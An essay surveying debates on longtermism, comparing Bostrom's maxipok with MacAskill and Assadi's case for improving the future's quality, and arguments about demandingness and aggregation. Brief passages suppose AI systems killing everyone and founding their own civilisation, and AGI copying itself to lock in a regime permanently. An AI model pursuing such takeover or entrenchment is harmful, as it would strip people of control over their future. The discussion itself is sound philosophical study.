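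Even when individual chances add up, they can be too small for any realistic group to make a meaningful difference. If all eight billion people alive each achieved the $10^{-20}$ reduction in existential risk that Bostrom considered in his most extreme calculation, the total reduction would be less than one in ten billion. So the comparison with voting supports the general priority he gives to reducing existential risk much better than it supports his claim about "even the tiniest" reduction.

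Judging humanity's prospects as a whole has a drawback too. If the second rule gives full weight to a donor who raises the chance of survival by $10^{-8}$, it also gives full weight to an action that raises it by $10^{-16}$. With $10^{16}$ lives at stake, that action saves one life in expectation, which certainly justifies the price of a pint. Balfour's mugger can therefore get his drink from someone who ignores extreme possibilities, provided that he claims he can make humanity's survival slightly more likely and doesn't promise anything better than the good future we already have a reasonable chance of reaching.

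The rule does discard the most extravagant futures. Suppose humanity has only a one-in-a-million chance of settling the galaxy and living there safely for a very long time. If the limit is one in 100,000, that possibility counts only for breaking ties, even though it may supply nearly all the expected value of survival. Preventing catastrophe could still be worth a great deal because smaller futures would still count, but we could no longer appeal to $10^{36}$ or $10^{52}$ lives merely because we cannot rule them out.

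## Whether survival or the quality of the future matters more

Even if total future value matters most and we can affect it without betting on absurdly small probabilities, Maxipok doesn't follow. We might do more good by improving the futures in which humanity avoids catastrophe than by making catastrophe less likely. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs.

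Beckstead had such changes in mind when he adjusted Bostrom's argument in 2013, though he used the term more broadly, counting an existential catastrophe as an extreme example. He contrasted them with changes that only make something happen sooner. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would soon have done so. But if different men had drafted the United States Constitution, Americans might still be living under different rules, because the document is hard to amend and so much now depends on it.

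Beckstead thought that future people could usually fix the problems we leave them. But they may not see something as a problem if their values have changed, and a bad convention may be more trouble to replace than to keep once it has become entrenched. He agreed that preventing extinction does more good than making the future a millionth better. Which to work on also depends on how much difference we can make to each and how many people are already trying.

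In an emailed reply that Beckstead published with his post, Bostrom said that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, since becoming stuck in a radically suboptimal state is one form of such a catastrophe. He also said that the usefulness of his concept depends on a sharp division between very good and very bad futures, and gave two reasons to expect one: extinction is nearly all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best path over time. He added that we can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until we arrive at "do what is best", which is true but gives no guidance.

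### Existential impact and trajectory impact

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, puts the disagreement into a formula. It compares an action $x$ with a baseline $b$, in which we simply waste the time or money. As before, $P$ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, now with a subscript for the action chosen. If catastrophe is worth zero, doing $x$ changes expected value by $P_xK_x - P_bK_b$, which we can rewrite as

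$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

The first term is the action's *existential impact*, the part of its value that comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, the part that comes from changing how good the future will be if no catastrophe occurs.

MacAskill and Assadi apply this to a case they call Strong World Government. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 per cent. The world's governments can remove that risk by forming a powerful world government. But it would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent worse at all later times. If we set $K_b$ at 1 and ignore other risks, $P_b$ is 0.99, $P_x$ is 1 and $K_x$ is 0.95. The existential impact is

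$$(1 - 0.99) \times 1 = +0.01,$$

and the trajectory impact is

$$1 \times (0.95 - 1) = -0.05.$$

The net effect is −0.04. Under maxipok, the governments should still unite, because that makes an OK outcome more likely.

The result depends on the danger lasting only one century. If the world would otherwise face the same 1 per cent risk in each of the next six centuries, it would have about a 94 per cent chance of surviving them all, and the world government would be slightly better than the alternative. Even if the numbers are unrealistic, maxipok recommends the worse option whenever a measure lowers the quality of the future by a larger proportion than it raises the chance of survival.

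### Whether futures fall into two groups

Such cases would not count against Maxipok if no action could make an OK future much better or worse. This roughly follows from Dichotomy, the claim that possible futures are nearly all either near-worthless or very good, with few in between. MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy in terms of the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe. They add that futures must remain divided this way whatever we do, since otherwise we might create a middling future or improve one.

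They accept that Dichotomy supports maxipok if we can meaningfully change the total probability of catastrophe and if differences within each cluster are very small compared with the gap between them. The size of the change in probability matters. Suppose every good future is worth between 98 and 100, and every bad one is worth almost nothing. Moving ten percentage points of probability from bad to good then adds about 10, far more than any improvement within the good cluster could. But if we can move at most a tenth of a percentage point, that adds only 0.1, and making the good futures worth 99 instead of 98 would be better.

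Dichotomy seems implausible at first. If a dictator gained permanent control of the world, the result might be anything from wonderful to horrific, depending on what the dictator wanted. MacAskill and Assadi nevertheless consider three ways to defend Dichotomy.

#### Convergence on good societies

The first of these defences is Bostrom's suggestion that good civilisations approach the best path. Just as a planet's gravity captures an object that comes close enough, a society that is good enough may end up close to the best it could be. If every society that could reach 1 per cent of the possible value goes on to reach 90 per cent, few futures will fall between those levels.

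The dictator is again a problem for this view. He might learn what is morally best and not care, or he might make sure he never hears moral arguments because he suspects they would change his mind. Even without a dictator, people might fail to discover what is best, or earlier decisions might prevent them from acting on it. Cultural evolution could push all societies in one direction, but people who understood what was happening might be able to stop it.

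Growing wealth gives a better reason to expect convergence. People get less and less from each extra pound they spend on themselves, whereas a pound spent on helping others may do as much good as the one before. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

$$1{,}000 \ln x + y,$$

where $x$ is what she spends on herself and $y$ what she spends on moral causes. She spends the first 1,000 units on herself and everything beyond that on moral causes. If she has a million units, she gives away 99.9 per cent, even though she cares only moderately about doing good. If future people are immensely rich and nearly all of them have some wish to do good, most resources might go to moral ends.

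MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish wishes don't fade in this way. A person might want to live for as long as possible, or collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Competition can also keep demand growing. Someone who only wants to be the richest person alive will stop wanting more once they are, but if many people want this, they may never stop. The argument also does not show that people's moral causes would be good. They might spend their fortunes on endless temples to a favourite god.

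#### Limited value

The next defence is that value has an upper limit, an idea also used to answer fanaticism. If the limit is low enough, most futures that avoid disaster come close to it, so they are about equally good. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, free, very happy and at peace, on an Earth whose natural environment has recovered. Most of us would not exchange this for a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of a better future, however good. This suggests that the common-sense utopia already has a large share of the maximum possible value.

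The limit must be low enough for ordinary good futures to approach it, but high enough that the world hasn't already reached it. If the background population is large, our entire future changes the total only slightly, so a view that limits value becomes nearly additive, much as the average view does. A future with twice as much happiness would then be nearly twice as good, so good futures would not cluster.

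Suffering raises a harder problem. Suppose we can either let the Solar System fill with beings in excruciating pain, or take a gamble that will either make this hell ten times larger or painlessly end civilisation before the suffering begins. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, we should take the gamble only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10 per cent. (The paper attaches this figure to the chance of the painless end, which seems to be a slip.) MacAskill and Assadi find this at least fairly plausible, and they think we could always make a hell twice as bad by making it much larger, which would mean there is no limit to how bad things could be.

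A view that limits the value of happiness but not the badness of suffering does not support maxipok. On this view, bad futures do not cluster in value, and making a terrible future less terrible could be the best thing we can do. The expected value of survival may also be negative. There are about $10^{22}$ star systems within reach. If a utopia in one of them comes close to the upper limit, a universe full of suffering could be more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best future is good. Even a one in $10^{22}$ chance of this happening could then outweigh all the good we might achieve. I doubt that anyone should rest a decision on such a figure, but someone who holds this view has no obvious way to ignore it.

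#### The best uses of resources

Dichotomy might also be true because the best use of matter and energy is enormously better than nearly anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best thing to produce "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium would be whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If the gap in value is that large, a civilisation that fills its galaxy with pleasant suburbs achieves almost none of the value it could have achieved by filling it with valorium.

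More exactly, the claim is that if we leave out harmful uses of resources and those close to the best, the remaining likely uses are on average less than a thousandth as valuable as the best ones. The claim is about likely uses because we can infer little about what people will make from the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Car factories, for example, routinely make working cars, even though almost no possible arrangement of metal is a working car.

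Some evidence supports the claim. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave in the same way. Both findings could be right if, say, a second newborn child adds little to the joy of the first, while holding a newborn is vastly better than eating ice cream.

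MacAskill and Assadi suggest testing our intuitions with a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of our lives so far, and three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. If we choose the ten years, we seem to think that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best we have known. Neither option involves risk, so risk aversion can't explain the choice, but a failure of imagination could, since we did not evolve to feel as much joy as possible.

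They remain agnostic about this defence, and human experience does seem to provide too little evidence to settle it. If something other than pleasure is valuable, it is even harder to say how much better the best uses might be. For example, it is unclear how many ordinary sunsets would equal the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

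Even if valorium exists, the future could have an intermediate value because different groups may control different parts of space. If the groups that produce valorium control 30 per cent of all resources, and nobody produces anything harmful, the future achieves about 30 per cent of what is possible. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent, raising these groups' share from 30 to 31 per cent adds 0.8 per cent of the best possible value, whereas raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds only 0.3 per cent. Individuals might likewise divide their budgets between good causes, bad ones and themselves.

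If millions of groups settle space and choose independently, their successes and failures will probably average out, leaving us little influence over the total. But if most of the groups descend from a few founding states, the founders' values could affect all those descendants.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue from our uncertainty about whether societies converge, whether value has a limit and whether valorium exists. If we give some credence to Dichotomy and some to theories on which value varies continuously, we will think overall that intermediate futures are quite possible.

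They concede that this is too quick, because Dichotomy might still dominate our expectations if much more is at stake when it is true. For example, if we assume that avoiding a stubbed toe has the same value on every theory, the best futures are far better on the valorium theory than on the others. But we would then also have to consider theories on which the best uses of resources are a hundred thousand or ten billion times as good as ordinary ones. Unless our credence in these theories falls at least as fast as the multiple rises, the most extreme theory always matters most, and we face the problem of the St Petersburg game again.

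Uncertainty about Dichotomy is a reason to consider trajectory changes, but it isn't enough to make them better than preventing catastrophe. Suppose a policy that makes survival more likely is worth 1 unit whether or not Dichotomy is true, while a trajectory change is worth 1.6 units if Dichotomy is false and nothing if it is true. The trajectory change is better only if our credence in Dichotomy is below 37.5 per cent.

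### Whether better values and institutions would last

Someone could grant all this and still favour survival, on the ground that only extinction has permanent effects. Empires and moral codes eventually disappear. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a narrower rule than maxipok, which is to maximise the chance that civilisation of human origin *survives*. If AI systems killed everyone and then built their own civilisation, it would have a human origin, so the narrower rule would give us no reason to prevent this.

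They also think civilisation is reasonably likely to enter a state this century that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They call this lock-in and consider it at least as likely as extinction. One way it could happen is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Human rulers die and their successors change their minds, but an AI system tasked with enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with the originals to check that its goals had not changed.

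Space settlement could also make the first division of territory last indefinitely, because star systems are so far apart that a group holding one might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. Earlier events could decide who benefits. A dictator who gains power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and still be in charge when AGI makes the regime permanent.

A lock-in may not be obvious when it happens. Greaves imagines a totalitarian government that has used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow. Only its inner circle knows this, so a resistance movement keeps hoping for victory. She thinks the catastrophe occurs when the dictatorship takes over, and that discovering the truth later would only reveal it. On her preferred account, whether an event is a catastrophe depends on what it would bring about, not on what it is evidence of.

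How long would a lock-in have to last for trajectory changes to compete with survival? In the Strong World Government case, suppose humanity later dies out at a constant rate $r$ per century, and escapes the authoritarian system at a constant rate $e$. The system then costs the future an average of

$$0.05 \times \frac{r}{r + e}$$

of its value. This is greater than the 1 per cent gained from avoiding extinction only if $e$ is less than four times $r$. If the later risk of extinction is 0.01 per cent per century, the system would have to last for an average of at least 250,000 years. No human institution has come anywhere near that. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that AI or space settlement will make lasting control possible, for which we have no historical evidence. Even a perfectly loyal enforcer might not preserve a constitution's effects, since it would have to apply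 old words to circumstances that the drafters never imagined.

This doesn't show that survival clearly matters more. Survival secures a vast future only if the time of perils ends, and the things people expect to end it include a stable world government and powerful AI. If such a system can keep us safe for a million years, it can probably preserve other features of society for just as long.

### How much room there is for improvement

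In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares survival and quality by how far each is from its maximum. "Surviving" is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we do. He measures Flourishing as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, which he defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of the outcomes we should expect.

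His illustration puts Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at 10 per cent, so a surviving future is worth 10 on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100. Guaranteeing survival alone would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10, an expected gain of 2. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would add 90 with a probability of 80 per cent, an expected gain of 72, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the whole risk of catastrophe.

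| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 0.44 |

The first three pairs of estimates are MacAskill's. In the last pair, ordinary good futures are already close to the best, as they would be if value had a low limit, so survival has more room for improvement. By this measure, the more important problem is the one further from 100 per cent.

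So the comparison depends on the reasons for putting Flourishing as low as 10 per cent. In two essays in the series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that a near-best future is a narrow target and that people are unlikely to converge on it. They compare such a future to a small island that a ship must find. One consideration they discuss is that value may be the product of many factors. If there are ten factors and we achieve 80 per cent on each, we get only about 11 per cent of the possible value, even though nothing has gone badly wrong.

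This is less alarming than it sounds, because a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one might still be far better than the world today. Its inhabitants might have no complaint, and they would have little reason to look for the missing 90 per cent. MacAskill thinks this helps explain why people neglect the problem. Nearly everyone wants to avoid dying in a pandemic, but few people worry that a wonderful future could have been ten times better.

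He adds that preventing extinction may do less good than the table suggests, because the worlds that need saving are more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable. Their futures, if saved, will probably be worse than average. This seems plausible, though it would matter less if the danger came mainly from bad luck.

The case for working on a problem depends on how much progress a given sum of money can make, as well as on the problem's size. On MacAskill's first pair of estimates, closing about 0.03 per cent of the gap in quality would do as much good as removing 1 per cent of the risk to survival. But we have a much clearer idea of how to detect a new virus than of how to bring future societies slightly closer to an ideal that nobody can describe. He regards this as the strongest argument against his view, and therefore concludes only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar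 priority.

Survival and Flourishing also make each other more valuable. If Flourishing is at 10 per cent, making survival certain adds 2 to the future's expected value, but if other people had raised Flourishing to 100 per cent, it would add 20. Someone who expects others to succeed in improving the future therefore has more reason to protect it.

### Where drastic loss begins

Bostrom's first reply to Beckstead still needs an answer. If the worst lock-ins count as existential catastrophes, people who follow maxipok will already try to prevent them, and the two sides disagree only about milder changes. Which lock-ins qualify depends on what counts as a "drastic" loss.

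Greaves, who understands lost potential as lost expected value, requires the loss to be a large fraction of what humanity's future is worth. Let $E$ be the present expected value, $E_C$ the expected value if event $C$ happens, and $E_X$ the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Then $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E - E_C > \alpha\,(E - E_X),$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction that counts as large. She suggests 90 per cent but says 50 per cent would also be reasonable, and she thinks the definition should be vague because the concept is. A regime that destroyed 60 per cent of the future's value would therefore be an existential catastrophe on one reasonable reading and a trajectory change on another. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper from the research organisation that published it, puts the line near the top of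 this range, at catastrophes that make the future roughly as bad as extinction would.

Counting more futures as catastrophic lets maxipok cover more of the lock-ins that MacAskill and Assadi worry about, but wherever we draw the line, the rule gives no weight to differences in value between futures on the same side of it. If the best feasible future is worth 100 and any future worth less than 50 counts as catastrophic, then under maxipok, changing a future worth 49 into one worth 51 is a success, while changing a future worth 5 into one worth 45 achieves nothing. This would do no harm if Dichotomy were true, meaning that few futures are anywhere near the line and those on each side are about equally good.

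Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition depends on the baseline as much as on the fraction of value lost. On MacAskill's first pair of estimates, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. An event that guaranteed a future worth 10 per cent would be a slight improvement, so it can't be a catastrophe by that definition. But such a future closely resembles flawed realisation, one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. If it counts as one, most of the futures in which MacAskill thinks we "survive" are existential catastrophes, and much of the work he recommends reduces existential risk.

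Greaves discusses a term from Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt that fits this situation better. An existential *eucatastrophe* is an event that at least roughly doubles the expected value of the future. If a superb future is about as likely as not, we can describe work towards it either as making it more likely or as making its absence less likely. If a superb future is very unlikely, we already expect to miss it, so it would be odd to call missing it a catastrophe. Achieving it would still be a eucatastrophe, and people who look only for catastrophes to prevent could easily overlook that opportunity.

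### A rule of thumb and its rivals

MacAskill and Assadi replace Bostrom's rule with the precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in its existential impact. If "near-best" means achieving 90 per cent of the greatest possible impact, "close to near-best" might mean 88 per cent. A single important decision in which the best option mainly improves the quality of the future would refute this claim.

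Bostrom's own version of maxipok is only a rule of thumb, so it can have exceptions and still be useful. A defender of maxipok might also hold a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which *most* lasting changes that take us away from the best futures lose nearly all the value those futures would have had. Aiming to reduce existential risk would then usually be a good guide, even if it failed for a galaxy split evenly between good and mediocre civilisations.

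This reply is partly convincing, but it does not protect Bostrom's claim of dominance, which is harder to defend if other ways of improving the future are about as good. To defend maxipok as a rule of thumb, we have to compare it with other rules.

MacAskill and Assadi propose that we work on "grand challenges", events in which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. These include existential risks of ordinary size, the design of a world government, the legal rights of digital minds and the division of territory in space. They suggest delaying irreversible decisions, for example by adding renewal clauses to major treaties or temporarily banning claims to resources in space. To improve the decisions themselves, they want to prevent any one country or company from dominating AI and to encourage moral reflection before anything becomes permanent.

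It is harder to agree on how to improve the future than on avoiding extinction. Governments that disagree about religion, democracy and property can all see a reason to stop an engineered virus from killing everyone, but deciding which values should govern distant galaxies would give them a new source of conflict. Anyone who tries to determine which values last is also seeking lasting influence over other people, and may be wrong about what is good. This objection applies more strongly to spreading particular values than to treaty renewals or limits on concentrated power, which leave later people free to disagree with us.

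### Keeping options open

Bostrom hopes that later generations will understand value better than we do. If he is right, survival has a further advantage, because those generations could still improve a mediocre society, whereas extinction would leave nobody to improve anything. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information, *option value*.

This can make survival worthwhile even when the future looks bad on average. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that survival leads to a future worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance that it leads to one worth −200. The expected value is −20. Now suppose that people in the bad future have a probability $q$ of recognising the problem and turning their society into one worth nothing either way. The expected value becomes

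$$0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times (1-q) \times 200 = -20 + 80q,$$

which is positive if $q$ is above 25 per cent.

Unfortunately, $q$ may be lowest in bad futures, where we most need it to be high. Such a future is likely to be bad because its rulers don't care about suffering, or because nobody can remove them. Option value is therefore greatest when power is widely shared and people are willing to change their minds. It gives us a reason to survive and an equally direct reason to prevent lock-in, since a permanent regime can remove our successors' choices without killing anyone.

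The two sides come closest here, because neither Bostrom nor MacAskill wants to decide now what the final outcome should be. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom said that a promising aim would be a civilisation we could trust to resolve moral uncertainty well where possible, and otherwise to find widely acceptable compromises. MacAskill calls his own aim "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks such a society would probably have very low existential risk, allow many moral outlooks and reflect carefully before making major decisions.

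They could still disagree about whether to form the world government. Accepting it removes a 1 per cent chance that nobody will ever choose anything again, while refusing it protects the diversity that might help later people choose well. Accepting it would probably keep more options open if they could dissolve the government once the danger had passed, but in MacAskill and Assadi's case they can never dissolve it.

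## From what is best to what we ought to do

Even if everyone agreed that accepting the world government would be better for humankind than refusing it, it would not follow that anyone had a duty to set it up. Bostrom's central claim does not establish that duty, because it applies only when we act from impersonal concern.

The claim does matter to people who already have that concern. If Bostrom's premises are true, a donor who wants simply to do as much good as she can, but gives to whichever appeal moved her most, is failing by her own standard. Her neighbour meets his own standard by supporting the hospice that cared for his father, so we need a further moral premise to show that he ought to give differently, or that someone who gives nothing ought to start. Consequentialists have such a premise, since they think we must always do whatever has the best results. Greaves and MacAskill look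 for one that people who reject consequentialism can also accept.

### The stakes argument

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* defends *deontic strong longtermism*, which applies to the same decisions as the paper's claim about value. On this view, we ought in these decisions to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. What we ought to do, in the paper's sense, depends on what we have reason to believe at the time, so an unlucky result doesn't make a good decision wrong.

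Two terms in their argument need explaining. A *side-constraint* is a moral rule against treating people in certain ways, such as killing them, even when this would do more good. A *prerogative* is a permission to favour your own interests and projects over the general good. The argument has two premises:

1. When the stakes are very high, there are no serious side-constraints, and the prerogatives are comparatively minor, we ought to choose a near-best option.
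2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.

It follows that in those decisions we ought to choose a near-best option. If axiological strong longtermism is true, every near-best option is also near-best for the far future, so we ought to choose one that is near-best for the far future.

The first premise is fairly modest. It allows that you may always save your own child and must never torture anyone, however much good you could do otherwise. Greaves and MacAskill support it by citing how people react to moral views that ignore the stakes. Kant held that you must not lie even to save a friend's life, and most people think this shows something is wrong with his view. In wartime, people may lose their ordinary freedom to enjoy luxuries, live with their families and even avoid serious danger.

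These examples support the premise less well when the stakes are high only in expectation. Kant's friend will probably die if you tell the truth. You could agree that a probable death overrides the rule against lying, and still deny that a one in a hundred million chance of saving humanity overrides anything. The wartime example is closer, since one soldier rarely decides a war. But many soldiers together do, so the example best supports a duty to join efforts that have a reasonable chance of succeeding.

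The second premise is most plausible when a donor has already decided how much to give. Sending the money to a pandemic research centre costs her no more than sending it to a museum, and neither choice violates anyone's rights. The premise is less plausible when she is still deciding how much to give, or when a society is deciding how much of its income to spend on the far future.

### Whether there is a duty to make the future go best

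A more basic objection is that we have no duty to make the future go as well as possible, even when doing so would require little sacrifice from us. Charlotte Unruh defends this position in a chapter of the volume edited by Greaves and colleagues. One reason for it is that we owe many of our duties to particular people, who could complain if we failed to fulfil them. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later will never exist to complain.

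Mogensen (2019), in *Staking our future*, used the non-identity problem to make a similar point against an earlier version of the stakes argument. A woman might do more good by waiting to conceive, because the child she would have later would be better off. Mogensen thinks waiting could be better without being obligatory. Likewise, we might do a great deal of good by changing who lives in the year 5000, and be fully justified in trying, without being obliged to.

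Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would excuse far too much. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, predicts that most of the damage will occur after 2100, and any serious climate policy will change who is alive by then. If the welfare of people whose identity depends on our choices creates no obligations, most of the apparent reason to limit climate change disappears, a conclusion they consider clearly wrong.

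The reply works better for some kinds of longtermism than for others. If we pollute the atmosphere, we cause results that later people will have to live with. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to live with the results, and a donor who ignores an asteroid has not caused it to hit the Earth. You can therefore accept a duty not to leave later generations a ruined planet without accepting a duty to make sure that later generations exist. Judging by the climate example, the stakes argument supports a duty to improve the future more strongly than a duty to prevent a peaceful extinction.

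We may have a duty to past generations to prevent human extinction. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that when people make a sacrifice for someone else's good, they entrust that person with a duty to get as much value from it as possible. Earlier generations made many sacrifices that benefit us, so we might betray their trust by letting humanity end. Finneron-Burns objects that the chance to make a sacrifice more worthwhile does not create an obligation, and that the argument assumes people benefit from being brought into existence. Even if we have such a duty, it is hard to believe that it gets stronger the more people we estimate the galaxy could hold, or that a soldier who died defending a village committed its descendants to settling space.

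### How much morality can demand

If we do have a duty to help the far future, it could ask for almost everything we have. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, illustrates this with a simple economic model. If a society earns a return $r$ on its savings and has a probability $\delta$ of extinction in each period, the share of its output that it should save for later generations is about

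$$\frac{r-\delta}{\eta r},$$

where $\eta$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With $r$ at 4 per cent, $\delta$ at 0.1 per cent and $\eta$ at 1, society should save 97.5 per cent. Setting $\eta$ at 2 halves this, but it also implies that someone who spends \$36,000 a year should give up as much as half of it to stop a person who spends \$360 from losing 1 per cent. The model is very crude, and economists dispute its assumptions, but a more realistic one could lower the figure a long way and still leave it very high.

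The natural solution is a prerogative that lets you count your own welfare $k$ times as much as a stranger's. Mogensen argues that the future is so large that no reasonable $k$ is enough. On Bostrom's conservative figures, a cut in existential risk of just over $10^{-8}$ is worth more than a hundred million lives, so you may refuse to die for it only if $k$ is above a hundred million. But if $k$ is that large, you never have to accept a risk of death greater than $n/k$ to save $n$ people. Greaves and MacAskill mention that cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death. You would then be allowed to refuse a 35-mile ride that was certain to save 90 people.

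A fixed limit on sacrifice, such as a fifth of a person's income, avoids this problem because it stays the same whether the future holds $10^{16}$ people or $10^{52}$. But it would also apply to someone who could certainly save humanity by giving a quarter of her income, and we would probably say that she must. A sensible limit might therefore depend on how likely the sacrifice is to succeed, which would again make small chances count for less than their expected value.

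Mogensen also finds that three familiar replies to the charge of excessive demands work less well once we consider the far future:

- Elizabeth Ashford argues that utilitarianism is so demanding only because extreme poverty makes the world a constant emergency. But in the savings model nobody is poor relative to anyone else in the same generation, and the demands are still extreme.
- Liam Murphy argues that we need do only what would be our fair share if everyone did theirs. If all rich people helped the poor, each might have to give only a little. In the savings model, by contrast, our sacrifice is worth *more* if later generations also save, and preventing extinction today is worth more if later generations are careful.
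- David Sobel points out that less demanding theories impose heavy burdens too, since they let poor people die while the rich keep their money. Future people can rarely make this complaint, because most of them would not have existed if we had acted differently. Present poor people can make it *against* a theory that diverts help from them to the far future.

The second reversal seems overstated for existential risk, because Mogensen's point is about cooperation by later generations. Cooperation among people alive today would still reduce what each has to do. If every rich country paid for pandemic monitoring and AI safety research, the cheapest measures would soon be fully funded.

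Greaves and MacAskill leave open where the limit on sacrifice lies, but they say that even if there is an absolute limit, society today and most people in rich countries are nowhere near it. That seems right, given how little anyone spends on the far future. So demandingness is a good objection to a duty to give nearly everything, but a poor one to a duty to give more than we do now. It is also irrelevant to where a donor should send money she will give away anyway.

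### Many small chances and one large claim

That donor may still face someone who will die without her help. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, describes a bystander who can stop a driverless train before it runs over an unconscious man. Stopping it will make all the passengers late. If there are enough passengers, their combined inconvenience might be worse than one death, yet it seems wrong to let the man die however many passengers there are. A common explanation is that we may not *aggregate*, or add together, the passengers' small complaints to outweigh his large one.

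Some moral theories forbid all such aggregation and require us to satisfy the strongest individual claim. Others allow it when the harms are close enough in size. On these theories, for example, we may save ten people from complete paralysis instead of one person from death, but we may not let someone die to prevent headaches.

Curran applies these theories to a philanthropist called Arthur. He can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die. Or he can fund AI security research for a country of a hundred million people, who all face the same one in a million risk of dying in a single AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk. It therefore saves

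$$100{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{5}{10{,}000{,}000} = 50$$

lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment.

We could compare each person's *prospects*. Each patient has a claim against almost certain death, and each citizen has a claim against a one in two million chance of death. To judge whether the citizens' claims are large enough to count against the patients', Curran asks whether you could refuse to save a stranger if helping exposed you to the citizen's risk. Suppose a child is choking across the road, and crossing to help carries a tiny risk of being hit by a car. Surely you must cross. So a tiny risk of death compares with near-certain death roughly as a headache compares with death, and Arthur may not add up a hundred million such risks to outweigh the patients' claims.

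Or we could consider *outcomes*, and ask what claims people will have once we know who lives and who dies. If the citizens' risks were independent, like the risk of a car accident, Arthur could expect the research to save about 50 actual people, each with as strong a claim as a patient. But the AI catastrophe will kill either everyone in the country or no one, so the research cannot save just 50 people, and it will almost certainly save nobody. Curran therefore discounts each citizen's claim by the small change in the chance of catastrophe, which leaves a hundred million very weak claims. Arthur must treat the patients on this approach too.

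Efforts to prevent existential catastrophe are nearly always all-or-nothing in this way. Curran also assumes that future people have the same claims on us as anyone else, so the objection would remain even if we solved the non-identity problem. In a separate chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, the theory that an act is right if we can justify it to each person it affects.

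The conflict doesn't depend on small probabilities. In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) imagines that Lisa has \$1 million to spend on medical treatment. She can save one life now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over several centuries. Views that limit aggregation favour saving the life. However, the case for preventing existential catastrophe does not usually rest on minor ailments, so Arthur's choice is the more important test.

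Greaves and MacAskill answer that limits on aggregation would also excuse people from duties they clearly have. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to any particular person's prospects, as could someone deciding whether to vote or to reduce her carbon emissions. At least some of these people had a duty to act. But Greaves and MacAskill concede in a note that none of them had to pass up the chance to save many identified people, as Arthur would.

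A better reply is that Curran's reasoning would make it wrong to spend money on many sensible precautions against floods and earthquakes whenever the same money could save a patient. Curran recognises this, and suggests that perhaps no moral theory can both support saving the man on the track and allow us to guard against disasters. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, is more hopeful, and argues that a theory that limits aggregation should sometimes favour preventing a small risk of serious harm to many people.

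The size of the change in risk also matters. You must cross the road to save the choking child, but it is much less clear that you must accept a one in a thousand chance of death to save a stranger. If you may refuse, Curran's test does not rule out adding up risks of that size. A government programme that cut everyone's risk of death by one in a thousand could therefore outweigh some patients' claims, even though Arthur's donation cannot. The limit on aggregation is thus a stronger objection to Bostrom's claims about minute reductions in risk, where his arithmetic is most striking, than to claims about larger ones.

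### What we owe to people alive now

We may also have stronger duties to our contemporaries than to people in the distant future. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that closeness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save people. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, considers the related idea that each generation may favour those nearest to it, as parents favour their children. He finds that this idea has several apparent limitations, but that most disappear when a decision concerns the whole global community, as climate policy does.

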